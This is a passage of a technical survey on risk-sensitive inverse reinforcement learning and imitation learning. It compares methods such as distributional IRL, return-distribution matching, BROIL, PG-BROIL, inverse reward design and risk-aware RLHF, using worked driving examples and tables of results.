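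The second test used recordings of mice exploring an arena without explicit reward. Wu and colleagues divided the behavior into ten types of movement, such as grooming and sniffing, and treated each transition between types as an action. They compared the rewards inferred from 159 sequences with dopamine levels recorded at the same time. The correlation between the inferred and measured means was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards account for roughly a tenth of the variation in dopamine. A skewed family of distributions matched the recordings best. Wu and colleagues had chosen that family because earlier neuroscience found dopamine signals to be asymmetric, so part of the match in shape comes from prior knowledge.

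The robot tests used three standard simulated tasks with rare penalties added. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, an agent that exceeded a speed limit lost 70 points one time in ten. The demonstrators were agents trained to maximize CVaR, and each learner had ten demonstrations. The new method averaged 3,469 on HalfCheetah, 886 on Hopper and 1,526 on Walker, close to the demonstrators' 3,540, 892 and 1,478. Copying the demonstrated actions directly gave 2,828, 346 and 1,321. In a related test on HalfCheetah, replacing the dominance loss with a comparison of means reduced the score from 1 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 for the worst variant to 1 for the best.

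These scores are average returns, so they don't show how bad the worst runs were. For HalfCheetah, Wu and colleagues also compared the learned return distribution with the demonstrator's across 200 runs. Their method matched the spread and tails much better than the Bayesian method did. With fixed rewards, their method came close to the demonstrators on Hopper (3,411 against 3,512) but not on HalfCheetah (7,779 against 12,175).

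They also tried other risk measures on HalfCheetah with the rare penalties. CVaR at 0.5 scored 3,384, almost as much as CVaR at 0.05, while CVaR at 0.9, which is nearly risk-neutral, scored 2,851. A strongly risk-seeking measure scored 445. A badly chosen measure can therefore greatly reduce the score, but a wide range of cautious ones perform about equally well. The designer can't use these scores to choose a measure in a real problem, because computing them requires the true rewards.

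A wrong choice would also distort the inferred rewards. Suppose a risk-neutral agent takes a gamble with a good average. A learner that assumes CVaR at 0.05 would have to infer that the gamble's bad outcomes are milder than they are, or that its average is higher than it is. A risk-neutral learner makes the opposite mistake with a cautious driver.

### Matching the demonstrator's returns

Lazzati and Metelli assume the reward is known and look for a policy whose return distribution is as close as possible to the demonstrator's. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which for returns is the average absolute difference between corresponding quantiles. Unlike the dominance loss, it counts differences in both directions. For example, the distance between equally likely returns of 4 and 6 and equally likely returns of 2 and 8 is 2.

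If the distance is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε and the CVaRs at level α by at most ε/α. Matching the return distributions therefore bounds the difference in CVaR at every level, but the bound is loose when α is small. For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the variances also differ by at most 4Hε.

The policy's choices have to depend on what happened earlier, as with the driver who stays close on exactly one of two stretches. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a coin toss gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the demonstrator then picks a second reward of 0 or 1 so that the total is always 1. A policy with no memory of the toss reaches a total of 1 in only half of its runs, however often it picks 1, so its distance from the demonstrator is 0.5.

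Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy based on the state, the step and the reward accumulated so far can reproduce the demonstrator's return distribution exactly. Learning a policy that depends on the whole history would take far too much data. Their policy takes each action as often as the demonstrator does on average over all histories with the same state, step and accumulated reward. To limit the number of possible totals, they round each reward to a grid with spacing θ, which adds an error of at most Hθ.

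Their first algorithm, RS-BC, estimates these action frequencies by counting and doesn't need to know the environment's transition probabilities. The second, RS-KT, does need them. It estimates the demonstrator's return distribution from the recorded totals, then uses a linear program to find the policy that comes closest to it. With S states and A actions, the number of demonstrations that guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is, up to constants and some logarithmic factors,

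RS-BC: SH⁶(A + ln(1/δ)) ln(1/δ)/ε³

RS-KT: H² ln(1/δ)/ε²

Halving the error therefore requires eight times as many demonstrations for RS-BC but only four times as many for RS-KT. The bound for RS-KT doesn't depend on S or A because RS-KT only has to estimate the distribution of a single number, the return. But RS-KT doesn't copy behavior that the reward doesn't measure. If two routes have the same returns, it may take either, even if the demonstrator always takes the same one.

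Lazzati and Metelli tested RS-BC and RS-KT on randomly generated environments and demonstrators. With two states, two actions and five steps, 20 demonstrations gave an average distance of 0.081 for RS-BC, 0.095 for RS-KT and 0.099 for ordinary behavior cloning, which ignores past rewards. With 10,000 demonstrations, the distances were 0.005, 0.011 and 0.068, so more data couldn't make up for ignoring past rewards. When the demonstrator also ignored past rewards, ordinary cloning did slightly better than both new algorithms because it had less to learn.

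In environments with 300 states, RS-BC still had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 demonstrations. The estimated return distribution that RS-KT would use was off by only 0.008, so the error of its policy would be at most about 0.016, apart from rounding. However, coarse rounding hurts RS-KT more. With θ = 0.5 in the small environments, its error stayed at about 0.11, which was worse than ordinary cloning.

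If the reward is unknown, the learner has to match the return distribution under every possible reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the transition probabilities are known, on the order of SAH³/ε² demonstrations are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes a solver for the resulting optimization problem, but they offer no practical algorithm for it. They also did not test their approach on real data.

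### What each method needs and recovers

The methods differ most in whether they infer the risk attitude or have the designer supply it.

| Method | Known in advance | Recovers | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope inference (Singh and colleagues) | Possible disturbances and their effects, cost features | Risk envelope, cost weights | Inferred |
| Utility learning (Lazzati and Metelli) | Rewards | Utility function | Inferred |
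| Risk-sensitive GAIL (Lacotte and colleagues) | CVaR level and its weight | Policy | Tail copied at a chosen level |
| Distributional IRL (Wu and colleagues) | Risk measure, prior, family of reward distributions | Reward distributions, policy | Chosen by the designer |
| Return-distribution matching (Lazzati and Metelli) | Rewards, and transitions for RS-KT | Policy | Copied only through the returns |

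Wu and colleagues compare methods partly by whether they produce a risk-aware policy. Their method and envelope inference look alike by that standard, although only envelope inference learns the risk attitude from the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli object that the prepare-and-react model behind envelope inference is less general than a Markov decision process. Their own algorithms require finitely many states and actions, whereas the envelope methods have predicted how real people drive.

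### Why a matched distribution need not transfer

A return distribution depends on the environment as well as the demonstrator. When the leader brakes 10% of the time, the CVaR driver keeps a gap of 0.4, which produces a cost of 0.36 if the leader brakes and 0.16 otherwise. When the leader brakes only 2% of the time, the driver narrows the gap to 0.08, and the average cost falls to about 0.02.

A learner that aimed for the old distribution could match it exactly behind the calmer leader by keeping a gap of 0.4 eleven times in twelve and 0.6 otherwise. Its average cost would be 0.18, because it would sometimes lag behind just to produce enough bad outcomes. If the leader brakes 30% of the time, the learner's closest match is a gap of 0.4, but the driver would choose 0.5, which removes the risk. Lazzati and Metelli don't propose using their method this way, and their guarantees cover only the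 environment that the demonstrations come from.

A return distribution also doesn't reveal the attitude to risk behind it, because a risk-neutral driver with a mistaken belief can have the same costs as a cautious one. A fitted utility function represents the attitude explicitly, but it can fail even in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli construct a case in which two utility functions both fit the demonstrations. A policy that is almost optimal under one is at least 1 below optimal under the other, on a scale from 0 to the number of steps. They note that a learner that only has to imitate can avoid this by copying the demonstrated policy directly.

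Inferred rewards are more promising because, as Villin and colleagues note, a reward can in principle carry over to new dynamics, unlike a cloned policy. When rewards are random, though, the learner has to get both the mean and the spread right. In the grid test, a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 had the same CVaR as a guaranteed reward of −1.06. If the agent could collect the reward 100 times independently, the CVaR of the total would be about 79 for the random reward and −106 for the guaranteed one. Wu and colleagues evaluated their policies only in the environments of the demonstrations, where an error in the mean or spread might not show.

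They leave inferring the risk measure to future work. Inferring it would add another ambiguity, because a learner could explain the same avoidance by a larger spread of returns and milder caution. For example, with a mean return of 1, a standard deviation of 1 under CVaR at 0.05 gives the same value as a standard deviation of about 2.6 under CVaR at 0.5.

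## The learner's own caution about uncertain costs

A learner can also apply a risk measure to its own uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants. Demonstrations usually leave several cost functions possible, and a robot may have to act before it knows which one is right. It can use CVaR to guard against the worse ones. The mathematics is the same as before, but the caution is now the learner's or its designer's rather than the demonstrator's.

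Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to one hypothesis about the costs, H1, and 0.1 to another, H2. The table shows the cost of two plans under each hypothesis.

| | H1 (90%) | H2 (10%) | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Plan B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Plan A has the lower mean cost, but plan B has the lower CVaR. The worst fifth of the probability contains all of H2, which has probability 0.1, and another 0.1 from H1, so plan A's CVaR is (0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 1)/0.2 = 5.5. This comparison doesn't depend on the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

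The two cases differ in who is uncertain and what they are uncertain about. Papers often call uncertainty about chance events "aleatoric" and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge "epistemic". That distinction doesn't quite separate the two cases, because a demonstrator can lack knowledge too, like the driver who doesn't know how often the leader brakes.

### Planning over many possible rewards

The probabilities of the hypotheses can come from Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. It starts with a prior distribution over reward functions R and updates it with the demonstrations D:

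P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π exp(β Q_R(x, u)) / Σ_u′ exp(β Q_R(x, u′))

The product runs over the demonstrated pairs of state x and action u, and Q_R(x, u) is the best expected return after taking u in x if R is the true reward. Because this usual noisy choice rule depends on expected return, Bayesian IRL assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator. An algorithm explores the possible rewards by a random walk that spends more time on rewards that make the demonstrations more likely. Each step requires solving the planning problem again.

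The result is a list of plausible reward functions, called a posterior sample. Earlier methods mostly planned for the average reward on the list, the most likely one or the worst one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise called BROIL:

maximize λ E[v(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[v(π, R)]

Here v(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under reward R, and CVaR is the mean of the lowest fraction α of these values. Brown and colleagues write 0.95 for what is α = 0.05 here. At λ = 1 the robot plans for the average reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only these lowest values. The designer chooses both α and λ. Brown and colleagues say they don't try to match the demonstrator's risk sensitivity, so the policy may be safer than the demonstrations.

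Because v already averages over everything that can happen in the world, the robot is cautious about which reward is correct but risk-neutral about chance outcomes. It can therefore sometimes lower its CVaR by randomizing between plans. Suppose plan B is unavailable, but a plan C costs 3 under H1 and nothing under H2, which gives it a CVaR of 3. If the robot picks A a quarter of the time and C otherwise, its expected cost is 2.5 under both hypotheses, so its CVaR falls to 2.5. The objective gives no extra weight to the case where H2 is true and the robot happens to pick A, which costs 10. With static CVaR over outcomes, randomizing can't lower the CVaR below that of the best single plan.

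BROIL is also much easier to compute than CVaR over outcomes. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem is a linear program. The robot doesn't need to track a running budget, because it compares average returns under fixed hypotheses. Solving a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, while a 2015 method for CVaR over outcomes took two hours on a grid of similar size.

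Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on a machine with four stages of wear. Leaving worn parts in place was cheap on average but might be very expensive, especially late in the machine's life. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set α = 0.01. At λ = 1 the policy never replaced parts. At λ = 0 it always replaced them in the last stage and randomized between replacing and keeping them in the two stages before, as in the choice between plans A and C. Accepting a slightly lower average return greatly improved CVaR.

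### Rewards need a reference point

Demonstrations can't reveal a constant added to the cost of every plan. But if only one hypothesis includes such a constant, it can change which plan a cautious learner chooses. If H1 adds 9 to the cost of both plans, plan A costs 10 under either hypothesis, while plan B costs 12 under H1 and 3 under the other. CVaR at α = 0.2 is now 10 for A and 12 for B, so the robot switches to A, even though the difference between the plans' mean costs is still 1.1.

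The scale of each hypothesis matters in the same way. Brown and colleagues set this scale by giving every vector of reward weights the same length, which is a convention rather than something the robot has learned about the person.

A second version of BROIL deals with the constant by measuring each policy against the demonstrator's own performance under the same hypothesis. If the demonstrator used plan B, plan A's cost is 2 lower under H1 and 7 higher under H2, whatever the constants are. The CVaR of A's extra cost is 2.5, so the robot stays with B.

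The two versions behaved differently in a small grid of white and red cells. The single demonstration reached the exit through white cells only, and the robot had to plan from a corner where the shortest route crossed red ones. At λ = 0, the version with a reference point avoided red completely. The version without one took the shortcut, because white cells probably carried a penalty too and a long detour would add up those penalties. Both did better than maximum entropy IRL and a worst-case method. But Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the same posterior that BROIL optimizes, so the comparison favored BROIL and didn't test whether the posterior was right.

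Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had faced the same problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, with a different kind of evidence. Their learner treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence of what the designer wants, assuming that this reward leads to good behavior, on average, in the environment the designer had in mind. In their example, the designer thinks of dirt and grass but forgets about lava. Every possible penalty for lava fits the written reward equally well, so the robot remains very uncertain about lava.

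The robot then plans for the worst reward function in a posterior sample, chosen either once for the entire route or separately at each step. Choosing at each step was much more reliable in tests, probably because a single sampled function rarely penalizes every unfamiliar kind of terrain. The average features of the behavior in the training environment worked best as a reference point. On test maps with 5% lava, robots that planned this way entered it less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when lava had no feature of its own and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each cell, though the robots avoided lava less reliably if a classifier had first sorted the cells into the known terrain types.

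The main drawback, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is that such a robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious policy as one that keeps the variance of the reward low. This aim differs slightly, because variance also penalizes a state that every hypothesis rates as good but to different degrees.

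### Larger tasks

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same runs under every reward function in the posterior sample.
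3. Find the reward functions under which the policy does worst, up to a total probability of α.
4. Improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, giving these reward functions extra weight.

With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.05, a reward function in the tail gets six times the weight of an equally likely one outside it. The extra scoring requires more computation but no additional runs.

Two of the tests used simulated robots. In TrashBot, a robot had to collect trash without entering a gray border, and a person had ranked three pairs of demonstrations. In Reacher, a robot arm had to touch a target, and sometimes a region that none of the demonstrations had entered was in the way. The table gives averages per episode.

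| Method | Trash collected | Steps in gray border | Steps at target | Steps in unknown region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The comparison with the average reward is the most informative because both methods used the same posterior. In Reacher, the weight on the unknown region ranged from −1 to 1 but was positive on average, so the robot that planned for the average often entered the region. In TrashBot, caution also made the robot better at collecting trash. The average reward for staying in the white area was about as high as for collecting trash, so a robot could score well by idling there. Many individual hypotheses penalized the white area, and under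 those, only collecting trash earned a high reward.

RAIL, which is not designed to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk, did badly on both tasks. Javed and colleagues explain that it guards against bad runs under a single learned cost but does not account for uncertainty about the cost itself. That is a fair description, but RAIL also had less information in TrashBot, where it was given only the better demonstration from each pair. The TrashBot figures use the best value of λ that Javed and colleagues tried, and the Reacher results come from three training runs with a large spread. Very small values of λ could make training unstable. In one navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

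### What more data changes

A learner should become less cautious as it learns. In the first example, the robot switches from plan B to plan A once the probability of H2 falls below about 4.4%, even though α stays at 0.2. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) prove a general result of this kind for problems where the transition probabilities are unknown and the rewards are known. An agent that applies CVaR to its posterior underestimates the value of a policy on average, and the underestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it.

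There is no reason for a demonstrator's caution about known odds to fade like this. The driver who minimizes CVaR at α = 0.25 and knows that the leader brakes one time in ten will keep the same gap after a thousand more trips.

Uncertainty about costs may also persist if the data contain no information about them. The robot can't learn about lava from maps without lava, however many it sees. Similarly, Villin and colleagues show that demonstrations leave rewards uncertain when the training environments don't reveal them.

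### Preference feedback

Many systems now learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models, people choose which of two outputs they prefer and the learner fits a reward to their choices. Several recent papers add a risk measure to this method, usually to account for chance events rather than uncertainty about the reward.

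*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* applies CVaR to the total reward of a run, at a level fixed by the learner's objective. It assumes that people compare finished runs by their total reward, apart from noise, and that an adversary may flip some of the answers. The learner is cautious about chance outcomes but optimistic about uncertain costs. Among the reward functions that fit the answers well enough, it plans for the one that gives its best policy the highest value, which encourages exploration.

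Flipped answers are especially harmful under CVaR, because an error that affects only the worst runs can count up to 1/α times as much. The method gives less weight to comparisons the learner knows little about. With known transition probabilities and 20 flipped answers in 6,000 episodes, its cumulative loss was about 2,600 to 2,700, roughly half that of a version that weighted all answers equally (about 5,400 to 5,500).

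Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, fit separate models of helpfulness and harm. They want a new language model's harm costs to be lower than a reference model's across the whole distribution, so they require the total amount by which the new model's cost quantiles fall below the reference model's to reach a set level. This constraint has the same form as Wu and colleagues' dominance loss.

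The developer can express any of a broad class of spectral risk measures by giving some quantiles more weight. The measure accounts for variation in prompts and responses, but not for errors in the harm model. As written, the constraint also ignores quantiles that get worse. If the reference costs are 4 or 6 with equal probability and the new ones are 0 or 8, the sum is 2 even though the worst cost rises from 6 to 8. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive sum doesn't prove dominance. In their tests, the method produced less harmful responses than a constraint on average harm, with competitive helpfulness.

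Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, train a language model to win comparisons against a copy of itself. They apply convex risk measures, which need not be positively homogeneous, to the opponent's possible responses. A response that beats most alternatives but loses badly to a few therefore gets a worse score than its average suggests. Because the two players' chances of winning add up to one, translation invariance lets them train a single model instead of two. They report better safety scores with no significant drop in how often people's preferences favor the model.

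The measure can also cover differences between groups of annotators. A response that wins 90% of comparisons in one group and 30% in another has the same average as one that wins 60% in both, but the second scores better under a cautious measure. This disagreement between people would remain even if the learner had exact information about everyone's preferences.

The next table lists what each risk measure covers and who sets the level of caution.

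| Method | Uncertainty covered | Who sets the caution | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope inference (Singh and colleagues) | Events in the world | Demonstrator | Has a coherent risk measure |
| BROIL (Brown and colleagues) | True reward | Designer | Risk-neutral, with noise |
| Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | True reward | Designer (worst case) | Judges a written reward by its average result |
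| CVaR with flipped answers (*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*) | Events in a run | Designer | Compares total rewards, with noise |
| Dominance constraint (Chittepu and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | Developer | Compares rewards and harms, with noise |
| Preference game (Horwitz and colleagues) | Opposing responses, optionally prompts and annotators | Developer | Preferences need not follow a single reward |

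Only the approach in the first row infers anything about a person's attitude to risk. Risk-sensitive GAIL combines features of both rows, because its CVaR covers chance events while its search for the least favorable cost function reflects the learner's uncertainty about the true cost.

### Counting caution twice

A cautious learner can go wrong if it has already mistaken the demonstrator's caution for a cost. For example, when a driver hangs back by 0.4 behind a leader that brakes one time in ten, a risk-neutral learner gives closeness under braking a weight of k = 6, which already includes all of the driver's caution.

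Now the designer, knowing that people are careful on the road, has the robot plan cautiously with the learned costs. The table shows the gaps it would keep, and the last column gives the risk that the driver would assign to each gap. For caution about k, suppose the learner assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to k = 3, 6 and 9. Every CVaR uses α = 0.25.

| How the robot plans | Gap | Driver's own CVaR |
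|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, k = 6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Expected cost, CVaR over k | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| CVaR over braking, k = 6 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| CVaR over braking and over k | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Most of the damage comes from applying CVaR to braking, because this repeats an adjustment that k already includes. The driver would find the resulting gap about twice as bad as their own.

Caution about k does less harm, at least behind this leader. A learner that knew the driver's risk measure and gave k = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 equal probability would also widen the gap from 0.40 to 0.50. The two learners choose different gaps if the leader brakes 30% of the time. Caution then widens the gap from 0.50 to 0.55 for the learner with the right risk measure, and from 0.72 to 0.79 for the mistaken one. The driver would choose 0.50. Caution can't correct the mistaken learner's error, because none of its hypotheses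 includes the driver's actual risk measure.

Brown and colleagues' grid had no chance events, so this problem couldn't arise there. Asking people to compare finished runs also partly protects against it. Someone comparing two completed drives already knows how both turned out, so their attitude to risk doesn't distort the costs inferred from their answers. This works only if they judge the drives by what happened. If they mark down a lucky drive because it was reckless, their attitude to risk affects their answers again.

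### Using both kinds of caution

The two kinds of caution should be handled differently. A robot can reduce its doubt about costs by asking about preferences, but asking won't make the leader less likely to brake. The robot should also learn how much risk a passenger wants to take, while the caution it needs when it doesn't understand the passenger depends on the application. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unknown object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the floor.

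Keeping them separate doesn't mean using only one. A hypothesis can be a pair, a cost function c together with a risk measure ρ, and the robot can then

minimize over π: CVaR_α over (c, ρ) of ρ(C_c(π))

where C_c(π) is the uncertain cost of policy π under c. The inner measure ρ belongs to the demonstrator and the outer CVaR to the learner.

Two possible pairs for the driver are k = 1 with CVaR at α = 0.25 and k = 6 with risk neutrality. Both predict a gap of 0.4 behind the familiar leader, so the robot has no disagreement to guard against there. Behind the leader that brakes 30% of the time, they recommend gaps of 0.50 and 0.72, respectively. If the pairs are equally likely and the robot limits its worst loss relative to each pair's own best choice, it keeps a gap of about 0.55.

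In practice, though, the data rarely allow this. Three ranked pairs of demonstrations left even TrashBot's reward weights unclear, and adding an unknown risk measure would widen the posterior further. Where demonstrations can't distinguish between combinations of reward and risk measure, the prior determines their relative probabilities. The computation also gets harder, because ρ generally isn't linear in the occupancy measure and BROIL's linear program no longer applies. Brown and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt risk-averse IRL to their setting.

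A rough version may still be useful. The calculation for the driver used only two pairs, and it kept the robot much closer to the driver's own choice than the risk-neutral costs did. Before adding CVaR over outcomes, a designer who can't do even a rough calculation can at least check how the learner inferred its costs. If the learner assumed risk neutrality and the demonstrators faced real danger, the inferred costs probably already include some of the demonstrators' caution.
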